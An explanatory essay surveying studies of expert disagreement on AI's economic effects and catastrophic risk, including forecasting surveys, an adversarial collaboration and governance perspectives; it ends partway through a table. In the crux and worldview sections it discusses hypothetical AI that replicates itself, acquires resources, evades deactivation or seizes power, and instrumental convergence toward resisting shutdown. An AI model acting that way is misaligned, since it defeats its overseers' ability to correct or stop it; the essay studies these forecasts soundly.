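Understanding AI's *17 predictions for AI in 2026* (2025) predicted that models would improve rapidly that year but that their full economic impact would take longer to arrive. In principle, someone could accept the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 and still expect an unremarkable economy in 2028. That position is harder to defend if very capable AI might do some of the organisational work of adoption itself, such as training staff or redesigning records systems. How much of this work it could do depends partly on its capabilities.

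The panel's experts expect AI to have large effects, but not immediately. In the eighth wave, they estimated where AI's impact by 2040 would fall on forecaster Nate Silver's ten-point scale of technological importance. On average they gave a 35 per cent chance to level 8, a "technology of the century" such as electricity, 24 per cent to level 9, which includes agriculture, and 11 per cent to level 10, which includes the rise of humans. Among people who had also answered nine months earlier, the average expected level rose by 0.20 for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters.

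Economists' published estimates of AI's economic effects differ widely. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* contrasts Daron Acemoglu's projection that AI will raise US productivity by 0.71 per cent over ten years with Anton Korinek's scenarios, in which economic growth reaches 18 per cent a year. Acemoglu's figure amounts to about 0.07 per cent a year, and Korinek's is more than 200 times larger. The two figures don't contradict each other, because Acemoglu was estimating the effect of AI that firms could realistically adopt soon, while Korinek was modelling an economy that already has AGI.

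The economist Tom Cunningham thought that economists disagreed about AI's economic effects mostly because they disagreed about what AI would be able to do. In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025), he collected published estimates, including 1.5 percentage points of extra growth a year from Goldman Sachs and 2.8 points from a group of academics. He concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics".

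### Three scenarios

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) tested Cunningham's claim by surveying 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Participants predicted US growth and other outcomes, first overall and then assuming AI had reached one of three levels by the end of 2030.

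| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student | Automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells | AI cuts years of research to months or days |
| Software | AI handles half of freelance jobs that take a day | AI handles almost all freelance jobs that take five days | AI surpasses all freelance software engineers |
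| Robots | Robots unload dishwashers in some homes | Robots do the dishes as fast as people | Robots can help in any home or factory |
| Economists' average probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Economists' median forecast of annual growth to 2030 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |

An ability counted only if AI could match humans on cost and reliability. The scenarios described what AI could do, and participants had to judge how widely people would use it.

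The overall forecasts were close to recent history. The median economist and the median AI expert both expected annual growth of 2.5 per cent to 2030. Their forecasts for 2050 differed more. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expected growth of 3.5 per cent and the median AI expert expected 5.3 per cent. The economists thought rapid progress would reduce the share of adults working or looking for work from 62 to 55 per cent by 2050. In their written reasons, participants cited slow adoption, shortages of infrastructure, political instability and ageing populations.

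These averages cannot show why individuals' forecasts differ. Two economists may predict different growth because they expect different AI progress, or because they expect the same progress to have different economic effects.

### Splitting up the variance

Karger and colleagues separated these causes with the law of total variance. Variance measures how widely a set of numbers is spread: it is the average squared distance from the mean. If the numbers fall into groups, the law states that

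total variance = average variance within the groups + variance of the group averages.

In symbols, Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | G)] + Var(E[Y | G]), where Y is economic growth and G is the group. Karger and colleagues grouped the forecasts by scenario and then by forecaster, which splits the variance into four parts. They combined the slow and moderate scenarios because they had asked forecasters for full ranges of outcomes only for the rapid scenario and for the future overall.

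To illustrate what the method detects, suppose Ana predicts average growth of 4.8 per cent and Ben predicts 3.2 per cent. There are two possible reasons for the gap.

**They disagree about AI progress.** Ana and Ben both expect economic growth of 6 per cent if AI progress is rapid and 2 per cent if it is not. Ana thinks rapid progress is 70 per cent likely, while Ben thinks it is 30 per cent likely.

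**Ana and Ben disagree about the economic effects of rapid AI progress.** Both think rapid progress is 50 per cent likely and expect economic growth of 2 per cent without it. With rapid progress, Ana expects growth of 7.6 per cent and Ben expects 4.4 per cent.

Their overall forecasts are 4.8 and 3.2 per cent in both cases. Suppose too that each of them is somewhat unsure about growth within every scenario, with a variance of 1. The method then gives these results:

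| Part of the variance | Disagreement about AI | Disagreement about economics |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 0 | 1.28 |
| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 3.36 | 4.00 |
| Disagreement about how likely the scenarios are | 0.64 | 0 |
| **Total** | **5.00** | **6.28** |

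In the first case, Ana's and Ben's probabilities are each 0.2 away from their average of 0.5, and rapid progress adds 4 points to growth, so their disagreement contributes 0.2² × 4² = 0.64. In the second, their forecasts for the rapid scenario are each 1.6 points away from their average of 6, and the scenario has a 50 per cent chance, so their disagreement contributes 0.5 × 1.6² = 1.28.

For growth to 2030, the real forecasts gave these shares of the total variance:

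| Part of the variance | Economists | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 79.7% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 14.3% |
| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.5% |
| Disagreement about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% | 0.5% |

Of the total, 78.7 per cent comes from each economist's uncertainty about growth within a given scenario, so even an economist who knew how far AI would advance would remain very unsure about growth. Another 4.9 per cent comes from each economist's doubt about which scenario will happen, which brings uncertainty to more than four-fifths of the total. The rest is disagreement, with 16.1 per cent coming from economists who expect different growth in the same scenario and 0.3 per cent from the different odds they give the scenarios. About 98 per cent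 of the disagreement therefore concerns growth within a scenario, which seems to contradict Cunningham.

The AI experts' results are similar, but they pool 25 policy researchers with 27 people from industry, so readers cannot tell whether policy researchers follow a pattern of their own. For the share of adults in the labour force in 2050, disagreement within scenarios made up 61.7 per cent of the AI experts' variance, compared with 39.7 per cent for economists. On that question, the AI experts' disagreement with one another contributed more to the variance than their individual uncertainty did.

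### Whether the result refutes Cunningham

Despite the 0.3 per cent figure, economists disagree about how likely rapid AI progress is. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7 per cent or less, and another quarter gave it 20 per cent or more. These differences hardly affect their growth forecasts because the typical economist thinks rapid progress would add only about one percentage point to annual growth by 2030. A gap of 13 percentage points in probability therefore changes the forecast by about 0.13 points. If they believed that rapid progress would bring growth of 30 per cent a year, as some writers have suggested, the same gap would change the forecast by several points.

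The survey also covered a narrower range of opinion than the published forecasts do. No group's median came near 30 per cent growth, and Karger and colleagues accept that they may have missed people with the most extreme expectations of AI. They also suspect that the historical data the survey showed participants pulled their forecasts towards past rates. Cunningham could therefore be right about the gap between Acemoglu and the people who expect explosive growth, while Karger and colleagues are right about most economists.

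Another problem is that each scenario combines research, software, robots and other abilities, and Karger and colleagues told participants to choose the best overall match even if progress was uneven. One economist might imagine the rapid scenario with excellent robots and another with clumsy ones. If they then predicted different growth, the method would count this as a disagreement about economics, even though they were imagining different AI. Karger and colleagues think the effect was small, because participants who departed from the descriptions usually did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

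*Taking AGI Literally* (Cunningham, 2026) suggests that the problem could be larger. Cunningham wrote that he had worked on the economics of AI for two years without ever really asking himself what would happen if computers could do everything humans can. Once he did, he concluded that "things would go bananas". An economist can read that AI "surpasses" people at most tasks and still picture something like better versions of today's software. That economist and a reader who takes the words literally would appear to disagree about economics, even though they are picturing different AI.

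Combining the slow and moderate scenarios has a similar effect, because it puts economists who expect slow progress in the same group as those who expect moderate progress. But the median growth forecasts for the two scenarios are only 0.6 points apart, so this probably explains at most one or two points of the 16.1 per cent. The results for 2050 are harder to interpret. The scenarios specify what AI can do in 2030, so any disagreement about AI progress in the following 20 years also counts as disagreement about economics.

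A second survey supports Karger and colleagues' main point. In February 2026 the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel answered a shorter version of their questions. Its median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20 per cent chance, twice as high as in the original survey, but still predicted growth of 2.5 per cent to 2030. Different economists answered each survey, so this does not prove that economists who change their minds about AI keep the same growth forecasts. But it is what one would expect if most economists thought that even very capable AI would change the economy slowly.

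## Disagreement about catastrophic risk

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. The two groups had from June to October to persuade each other, but neither moved much. The institute then ran a smaller, more intensive project in April and May 2023 to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the results in full, and *Risk Analysis* published a later version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in 2025.

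### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. The institute recruited 11 sceptics, who had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1 per cent, and 11 "concerned" participants, whom it expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10 per cent. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of them.

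For eight weeks the participants wrote forecasts, argued on an online forum and met in one-to-one video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute counted two kinds of event:

- Humanity goes extinct.
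- Humanity collapses and never recovers. Either the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars) or the population stays below 1 million, in both cases for at least a million years, starting before 2100.

This definition is very strict. It excludes a plague that kills nine in ten people if the survivors rebuild, and a permanent AI dictatorship over billions of miserable people. For this reason, a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary found the focus on extinction potentially misleading. The commenter broadly shared the concerned group's forecasts for extremely bad outcomes but thought extinction perhaps five times less likely.

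| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

After eight weeks, the most worried sceptic was still less worried than the least worried member of the concerned group. The two groups' forecasts converged slightly, but arguments do not explain the change. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them cited the policy response to AI. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and regulators and the public were starting to pay attention to AI.

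This stubbornness also appears in other fields. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that only about 34 per cent of the scholars surveyed said an adversarial collaboration had changed their own or their opponent's beliefs. Another 24 per cent said it had not, and about 41 per cent said it was complicated.

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the gap. The groups might have misunderstood each other, expected different events by 2030, expected different events in the longer run, or disagreed about matters much broader than AI.

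### Whether the groups understood each other

Some critics of the 2022 tournament suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments that AI could cause human extinction. In 2023 the sceptics therefore read essays that Open Philanthropy staff had recommended, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists in AI risk. At the end, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and the two groups' lists largely matched. Both groups, for instance, listed the difficulty of killing everyone among the sceptics' main arguments. The clearest mismatch was over the argument that people should guard against a terrible outcome even if it is unlikely, which the sceptics found stronger than the concerned group did.

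Rosenberg and colleagues call this "moderate" evidence against a misunderstanding in their summary and "strong" evidence in their conclusion. "Moderate" fits better, because people can repeat an argument accurately without seeing why anyone finds it convincing, and some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them. Still, the result makes it unlikely that another round of explanation would close most of the gap.

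### How to measure a crux

If the groups disagreed mainly about the next few years, their forecasts should converge as events in those years unfold. Participants and staff suggested about 250 possible cruxes, questions whose answers might change someone's forecast of catastrophe. Participants then spent about ten minutes each on 33 questions and about an hour each on four, one of which asks about events up to 2070 instead of 2030. For each question, they estimated how likely the answer was to be yes and what their forecast of catastrophe would be if the answer were yes.

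Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the calculation with an imaginary forecaster, Alice. She gives catastrophe a 20 per cent chance. She also thinks there is a 35 per cent chance that by 2030 AI will show behaviour aimed at copying itself and avoiding shutdown, in which case she would raise her forecast to 28 per cent. Her forecast after a "no" follows from these numbers, because her two possible forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, must average 20 per cent:

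0.35 × 28 + 0.65 × 15.7 = 20.

The *value of information* of a crux is the amount Alice expects to learn from it. A change from forecast p to forecast q counts as

D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The calculation uses logarithms because a move from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent often matters more than a move from 15 to 18 per cent. With logarithms to base 10, a "yes" is worth 0.0080 to Alice and a "no" 0.0027, so the crux is worth 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027 = 0.0045. An oracle that told her whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth 0.217. The crux is therefore worth about 2 per cent as much as the oracle, which would make it one of the concerned group's better cruxes.

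A crux's *value of discrimination* is how much two people, such as a sceptic and someone concerned about catastrophic risk, can expect its answer to reduce their disagreement. The best crux by this measure asked whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the leading AI models could plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade deactivation.

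| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a "yes" | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Risk after a "yes" | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk after a "no" | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Since the two disagree about how likely a "yes" is, the calculation needs a compromise. Blake's odds are 0.15/0.85 = 0.176 and Yael's are 0.315/0.685 = 0.460. The geometric mean of the two is 0.285, which corresponds to a probability of about 22.2 per cent. The expected gap is then

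0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7 points,

or about one point less than now. Rosenberg and colleagues give 21.48 points and a reduction of 5.35 per cent. The difference seems to arise because they measured the reduction on their logarithmic scale and then applied the percentage to the original 22.7 points. In plain percentage points the reduction is between 4 and 5 per cent.

Blake and Yael would converge only after a "no", which would make Yael less worried. A "yes" would widen the gap because both would worry more, but Yael's forecast would rise far more than Blake's. The expected gap does not shrink under Yael's probabilities for the two answers (0.315 × 30.3 + 0.685 × 19.2 = 22.7). The expected convergence comes entirely from giving some weight to Blake's view that a "yes" is unlikely.

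### What the cruxes revealed

The METR question, counting both its versions, was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. The runner-up was best for seven. The median sceptic gave a "yes" only a 1 per cent chance, but would have raised their estimate of the risk of catastrophe tenfold, to 1 per cent, if the answer had been "yes".

The answers to six questions would not have changed the risk estimate of the median member of either group. One question was whether US economic growth would average at least 4 per cent a year to 2030, and another was whether the US government would require tests of AI systems before their release. Many participants saw no clear link between growth and catastrophe, or thought 4 per cent too ordinary to mean much. People can therefore argue at length about AI's economic effects without coming any closer to agreement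 about the risk of extinction.

One question would probably have widened the gap between the groups' forecasts. The question was whether, by 2030, at least three of five named researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI pursue the aims people intend, would say that their estimate of the risk had halved. If they had, the median concerned forecast would have fallen to 6 per cent, and the median sceptic's would not have changed. Both groups thought this unlikely, so most probably the researchers would not change their minds and the concerned group would worry slightly more.

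These effects are small partly because of arithmetic. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent cannot consistently think there is more than a 10 per cent chance that they will later put it at 1 per cent, because 10 per cent of 1 per cent is 0.1 per cent. The institute also never asked about several cruxes at once, so nobody knows how much several surprising answers together would change people's estimates. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (*Conditional Trees*, 2024) later tried to find more informative questions by asking experts to build simplified networks of linked questions.

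Participants also sometimes predicted their own reactions poorly. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said that two AI disasters of increasing size would raise the risk of catastrophe to 37 per cent. After an hour's thought about the same question, the median answer was 17 per cent. Concerned participants mostly expected new policies to change their forecasts very little, but some lowered their forecasts that spring because governments had begun to pay attention.

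The wording of the questions also caused trouble. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the forum LessWrong pointed out that the clause about evading deactivation could be read as far harder to meet than the rest of the METR question, requiring a team of human engineers. Rosenberg and colleagues accept the general problem. When asked what would follow if an AI resisted being shut down, a worried person may imagine it defying a powerful government, while a sceptic imagines an incident that only technically counts as resistance. They would then give different answers even if they would react identically to the same event.

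One weak crux was whether, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture or one of the open Hilbert or Millennium Prize problems. The sceptics gave this a 20 per cent chance and the concerned group gave it 10. A "yes" would have left the median sceptic's risk estimate at 0.12 per cent, compared with 0.10 after a "no", and the median concerned participant's at 20 per cent, compared with about 24. The answer most likely to narrow the gap is a "no" on the METR question, which cannot come until the end of 2030.

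### The next thousand years

Both groups thought AI would very likely exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant domains by 2100, but they disagreed about what would follow. The median sceptic put the chance of AI reaching this level at 90 per cent, and the median concerned participant put it at 88 per cent.

A participant suggested asking about a wider set of bad outcomes over a longer period: extinction, a halving of the human population, and a collapse in well-being, defined as an average life evaluation below 4 out of 10. Each outcome counted only if AI caused it, whether through misuse, accident or aims of its own.

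| When the first bad outcome happens | Concerned median | Sceptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Never in that time | 60% | 70% |

In the last row, the two groups put the chance of a bad outcome at 40 and 30 per cent, the near-agreement that Rosenberg and colleagues emphasise. The sceptics' column adds up to more than 100 per cent because it lists medians of separate answers, which need not sum to 100.

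This comparison changes both the kind of outcome and the length of time. For the period before 2100, counting a wider range of outcomes reduces the ratio between the groups' estimates from more than a hundred to about five, but still leaves a gap of about 27 percentage points. Extending the period closes that gap, because the sceptics expect most of the danger to come after 2100. The two groups also worry about different dangers. The median sceptic gave a 4 per cent chance of a collapse in well-being through human misuse of AI by 2100, twice the concerned group's figure. The median sceptic gave a 0.02 per cent chance of AI intentionally causing extinction, compared with 12 per cent for the median concerned participant.

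Participants also estimated when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median answers were 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics, three of whom answered "never". Sceptics expected some important tasks to need people for a long time, robots to lag behind software, and societies to leave powerful AI partly unused. Some of the 405-year gap may also come from the question's wording. The commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether "displaced" covered people who follow the advice of AI systems that faithfully represent them, or who gradually merge with AI. Two forecasters who expect the same future could give different dates if they interpret the word differently.

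### Different starting points

Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claims were extraordinary. Sceptics thought it extraordinary that a species hundreds of thousands of years old would die out within decades. The concerned group thought it extraordinary that humans would survive alongside something much cleverer, given how many large mammals died out after humans arrived.

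A concerned participant with the alias Teshi described two habits of reasoning that lead to opposite conclusions. Sceptics tend to list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out. If there are five independent ones, each with a 50 per cent chance, the risk is 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent. The concerned group tends to list the things that must go right for humanity to survive. If there are five, each with an 80 per cent chance, the chance of survival is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, so the risk is about 67 per cent. Neither set of guesses looks unreasonable, and most of the difference comes from which outcome a person treats as the default.

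The groups also trusted different evidence. Concerned participants gave weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, such as the argument for *instrumental convergence*, which holds that AI systems with almost any goal would seek resources and resist shutdown because both help to achieve most goals. Sceptics had seen many persuasive theories about the future prove wrong, and they wanted to observe such behaviour before they were convinced.

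Each group would learn most if people like themselves changed their minds by 2030. For sceptics, the most informative question was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk at 5 per cent or more. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is because participants expect people whose reasoning they trust to change their minds only for good reasons, and doubt that it is simple deference.

This explanation fits the data well, but the study cannot isolate it. The institute chose the two groups because they disagreed, and it drew them largely from different professions. Superforecasters practise on questions that mostly resolve within a couple of years, for which past rates of change are usually a good guide. AI safety researchers work on a problem with few precedents. A sample of 22 people is too small to separate the effects of training, temperament and social circle from those of the arguments.

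### Arguments on a podcast

To find the sources of disagreement, Koçak and colleagues used language models to analyse what guests said about AI on the Lex Fridman Podcast from 2018 to March 2026. Two models independently broke each guest's arguments into conclusions and premises, and a third compared the results and created a final version. This produced 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks.

The models then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones on the same topic and checked whether one person could hold both. If not, they looked for the premises that clashed. They counted a clash as a "root" divergence if it would remain after the speakers resolved the others. The percentages in brackets show how often each kind of premise appeared in the arguments, which is roughly how often it would cause disagreement if all kinds were equally contentious.

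| Kind of premise | Existential risk | Jobs | Human relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | 40.1% (28.6%) | 37.8% (29.0%) | 42.3% (24.0%) |
| Forecast | 25.7% (10.7%) | 47.8% (18.9%) | 10.7% (12.1%) |
| Current fact | 19.0% (38.6%) | 7.5% (33.8%) | 6.9% (34.2%) |
| Value | 11.1% (16.6%) | 6.7% (15.8%) | 33.4% (25.6%) |

Definitions account for the remaining few per cent. The values figure in the last column is a share of all divergences, not only of roots.

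On existential risk, optimists argued that nobody has a credible route to superintelligence in the near term, or that AI lacks the drives that animals evolved. Pessimists argued that a superintelligence could pursue goals with no place for humans, or that the technology would advance faster than humans could oversee it. Disagreements about jobs most often stemmed from different forecasts, especially about whether new jobs would replace lost ones as they have before.

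The debate about AI companions was different in that better data on loneliness would not settle it. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion app Replika, said that conversational AI can measurably reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute her measurements, but he doubted that relief from an artificial partner was the same good as human company. Values and definitions caused more disagreement here than their share of premises would predict, but the excess was not statistically significant in a sample of only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions.

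### Whether values and definitions matter less

Going by these figures, people who disagree about existential risk should spend their time on causes and forecasts, and little on values or the meaning of words. That may be right for this podcast, but Fridman's guests are mostly scientists, technologists and entrepreneurs, and few of them study AI governance. Definitions and values probably come up more often in governance research, because researchers have to decide which systems a law covers and whose interests it protects.

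Speakers also leave many of these premises unstated. The models classified 39.7 per cent of definitional premises and 42.5 per cent of value premises as implicit, compared with about 5 per cent of forecasts. Koçak and colleagues anticipate the objection that unstated premises could hide a conflict of values, and offer two replies.

According to the paper, the models recovered unstated premises by working out what a speaker must have assumed for the argument to make sense. This helps, but it can fail when a word has two plausible meanings, because the argument may make sense with either. One of the paper's own examples illustrates this problem. The AI researcher Yann LeCun concluded that catastrophic risks are manageable through gradual development and countermeasures. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy concluded that controlling superintelligence is effectively impossible, because nobody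 can guarantee permanent safety. The models traced this dispute to a forecast, a causal claim and a factual claim, but not to a definition.

But LeCun could agree that no guarantee is possible and still call the risk manageable, as people do with aircraft. Part of the disagreement is about how much safety counts as control, and it might disappear if they had to avoid the words "control" and "manageable". They would still have a factual dispute, which the models did identify, about whether humanity could recover from a failure.

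The pairing step may have excluded more cases of this kind. The models searched for clashing premises only where two conclusions contradicted each other. They discarded 18 per cent of the opposing pairs on existential risk, 63 per cent on jobs and 74 per cent on relationships. Some discarded pairs concerned different aspects of a topic. In others, the speakers may have only appeared to disagree because they used the same word for different things. The percentages in the table leave out those pairs, though anyone studying verbal disputes would want to count them.

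Models also did the coding, which makes mistakes hard to spot. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments, found nothing invented and fully accepted 196. This suggests the extraction was reliable, but the figures for causes and values also depend on a later step, in which the models decided which premises clashed and what kind each was.

The second reply is that Rosenberg and colleagues reached the same conclusion with experts who had two months to bring out any hidden values. Both studies found that different forecasts and causal beliefs divide people. However, their 2023 project asked participants how likely a catastrophe was, and asked little about how bad it would be or what anyone should give up to prevent it. It also found deep disagreement about which evidence to trust, and the podcast study has no category for that. When LeCun and Yampolskiy disagreed about whether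 the history of technological countermeasures applies to AI, the models classified the disagreement as factual. Rosenberg and colleagues treated much the same dispute, between the sceptics and the concerned group, as a difference in worldview.

Both studies therefore support the fairly narrow claim that differences in how much people mind extinction seldom explain why they disagree about whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Values have more influence on what people want done about a given risk. One of the 2023 sceptics in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues thought a 1 per cent chance of AI killing 60 per cent of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25 per cent chance, because both were far too high. This sceptic might have given a government much the same policy advice as someone on the other side.

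## Why shared forecasts do not produce shared priorities

A forecast alone does not tell anyone what to work on. Take a researcher who thinks the field should concentrate on licensing the companies that build the most capable AI models. Her argument needs at least six premises:

1. Without new policies, someone is fairly likely to use AI to cause a disaster in the next ten years.
2. The disaster would be worse than most other harms from AI.
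3. Licensing would make it much less likely.
4. Governments could pass and enforce a licensing law in time.
5. The law would do more good than harm, counting lost freedom as well as lost money.
6. A government regulator is the right body to decide which models people may use.

The 2023 project on AI risk dealt mostly with the first premise. Researchers who agree on that premise can still disagree about any of the others.

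### Where researchers part company

To judge how bad a disaster would be, researchers have to compare very different harms. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate harms on a single scale. Its top level, "catastrophic", covered more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage such as permanent authoritarian rule. Saeri and colleagues acknowledged that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. Anyone who thinks so has reason to give work on surveillance and concentrated power higher priority, even if their forecasts stay the same.

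People equally afraid of AI can also disagree about whether a policy would make it safer. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a proposal for one government-led project that would give a single state a monopoly on the most powerful AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) objects that such AI would probably have goals of its own and might seize power. Some people could therefore see the project as the best protection against a catastrophe, while others see it as the most likely cause of one.

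Even a policy that would work may be impossible to enforce. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make this argument about limits on access to powerful AI in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons took a treaty, an international inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. The limits were enforceable only because the weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Kapoor and Narayanan see no equivalent for AI and think rival states can match the leading models within months. Supporters of controls can reply that AI needs advanced chips, which very few companies know how to make.

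The same essay warns that restricting a technology can do harm. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later officials undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. A researcher who thinks this story is typical will want strong evidence before restricting AI, while one who thinks a mistake with AI could be irreversible will accept more restrictions that turn out to be unnecessary.

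Finally, people can want the same rule but disagree about who should make it. Kapoor and Narayanan distrust emergency powers and executive orders because they bypass the processes that hold governments to account. One expert in the survey by Saeri and colleagues thought governments had even more responsibility than companies for managing AI's risks, since protecting the public ultimately falls to governments. Another expert put the main responsibility on developers because they decide a model's design.

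### A slowdown or better defences

A calculation shows how much one of these premises can matter. Suppose Ana and Ben run a foundation that can afford one campaign. Both think there is a 10 per cent chance that someone will use AI to cause a catastrophe in the next ten years, and they agree about how bad it would be.

One option is an international slowdown in building the most capable models. Both think it would cut the risk from 10 to 4 per cent if countries enforced it, and do nothing otherwise. The other is resilience, meaning better security for hospitals and power grids and faster vaccine production. Both think this would cut the risk to 7.5 per cent. They disagree only about whether countries would enforce a slowdown.

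| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with neither policy | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that countries enforce a slowdown | 70% | 20% |
| Expected reduction from a slowdown | 0.7 × 6 = 4.2 points | 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 points |
| Expected reduction from resilience | 2.5 points | 2.5 points |
| First choice | Slowdown | Resilience |

Ana and Ben would each change their preferred policy if their estimate of enforcement crossed 2.5/6, or about 42 per cent, so they would learn more by finding out whether inspectors can detect a hidden data centre. More debate about how dangerous AI is would not help. If both doubled their estimate of the risk to 20 per cent, and each policy still removed the same share of it, every expected reduction would double and the rankings would stay the same.

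Ben might even oppose a slowdown that required no sacrifice. Suppose an unenforced slowdown would raise the risk to 12 per cent, because careful developers would obey it and careless ones would take the lead. Ben would then expect the campaign to raise the risk by 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 6 = 0.4 points, while Ana would still expect it to lower the risk by 3.6 points.

The size of the risk matters again once the policies do harm themselves. Ana might think that attempting a slowdown would do as much harm as 3 extra points of risk, and that resilience would do as much harm as 1. With the original table's figures for a 10 per cent risk, the slowdown then has a net benefit of 4.2 − 3 = 1.2 points and resilience has one of 2.5 − 1 = 1.5, so she now prefers resilience. At a 20 per cent risk, the net benefits are 5.4 and 4 points, and she prefers the slowdown.

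### The same policy from different forecasts

People can also want the same policy despite very different forecasts. Suppose Ana puts the risk of a catastrophe at 20 per cent and Ben puts it at 1 per cent. The catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, and outside audits of AI companies would cost $5 billion and reduce the risk by a tenth. Ana expects the audits to save 0.2 × 0.1 × $10 trillion, or $200 billion. Ben expects them to save $10 billion, which is still twice what they cost. Anyone who puts the risk above 0.5 per cent should support the audits. Ana and Ben would disagree only if the same reduction in risk cost more, for example $50 billion.

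*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in the magazine Asterisk in November 2025, brought together three people who had written *AI 2027* and Kapoor and Narayanan, who had written *AI as Normal Technology*. The *AI 2027* writers gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for "strong AGI", AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can. Kapoor and Narayanan expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. Despite these different forecasts, both sides wanted independent audits, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government, and agreed that AI should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons.

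Most of these policies are fairly cheap, and several mainly give outsiders more information. The two sides agreed less about alignment research. *AI 2027* treated it as extremely important for strong AGI because it predicted that other ways of controlling AI would fail once AI became superhuman. Kapoor and Narayanan thought alignment research was helpful but put more trust in those other controls. The two sides could therefore support the same government policies and still divide a research budget very differently.

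Their forecasts were also closer than the distant dates suggest. At a two-day workshop in July 2025, people from both sides looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Everyone who wrote the essay expected the world of early 2029 to look basically like the present. The AI Futures Project has since moved its dates much earlier, so the same people might now find less to agree on.

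### Fifteen perspectives

Researchers who argue for a policy usually have a broader idea of how the world could get through the arrival of very powerful AI. In *Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance*, Maas (2022) listed 15 such ideas and summed up each in a slogan. One is a placeholder called "Perspective X", for anything he had not thought of. He planned to set out the assumptions behind the others later and, at a reader's suggestion, agreed to add the evidence that should change a supporter's mind. In the table, the advice comes from Maas, and the last two columns are inferences from his slogans.

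| Perspective | Advice | Main assumption | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Do research until it is clear how to act | Research can reduce the uncertainty in time | AI becomes dangerous while researchers still disagree |
| Pivotal engineering | Align the first AGI, then act decisively against unsafe systems | Engineers will get only one chance | Engineers can correct early failures |
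| Prosaic engineering | Develop alignment tools on existing AI and spread them | Tools that work now will work on stronger AI | The tools fail as models improve |
| Partisan | Help a responsible developer win the race | The winner will stay responsible | The favourite drops its safety promises under pressure |
| Coalitional | Set up a joint AGI programme | Rivals will give up their own projects | Members run secret projects |
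| Anticipatory | Pass rules now for future AI | Lawmakers can foresee what future AI will be like | The rules cover the wrong systems |
| Path-setting | Use rules for today's AI to set good precedents | Later governments will follow them | Governments drop the precedents when the stakes rise |
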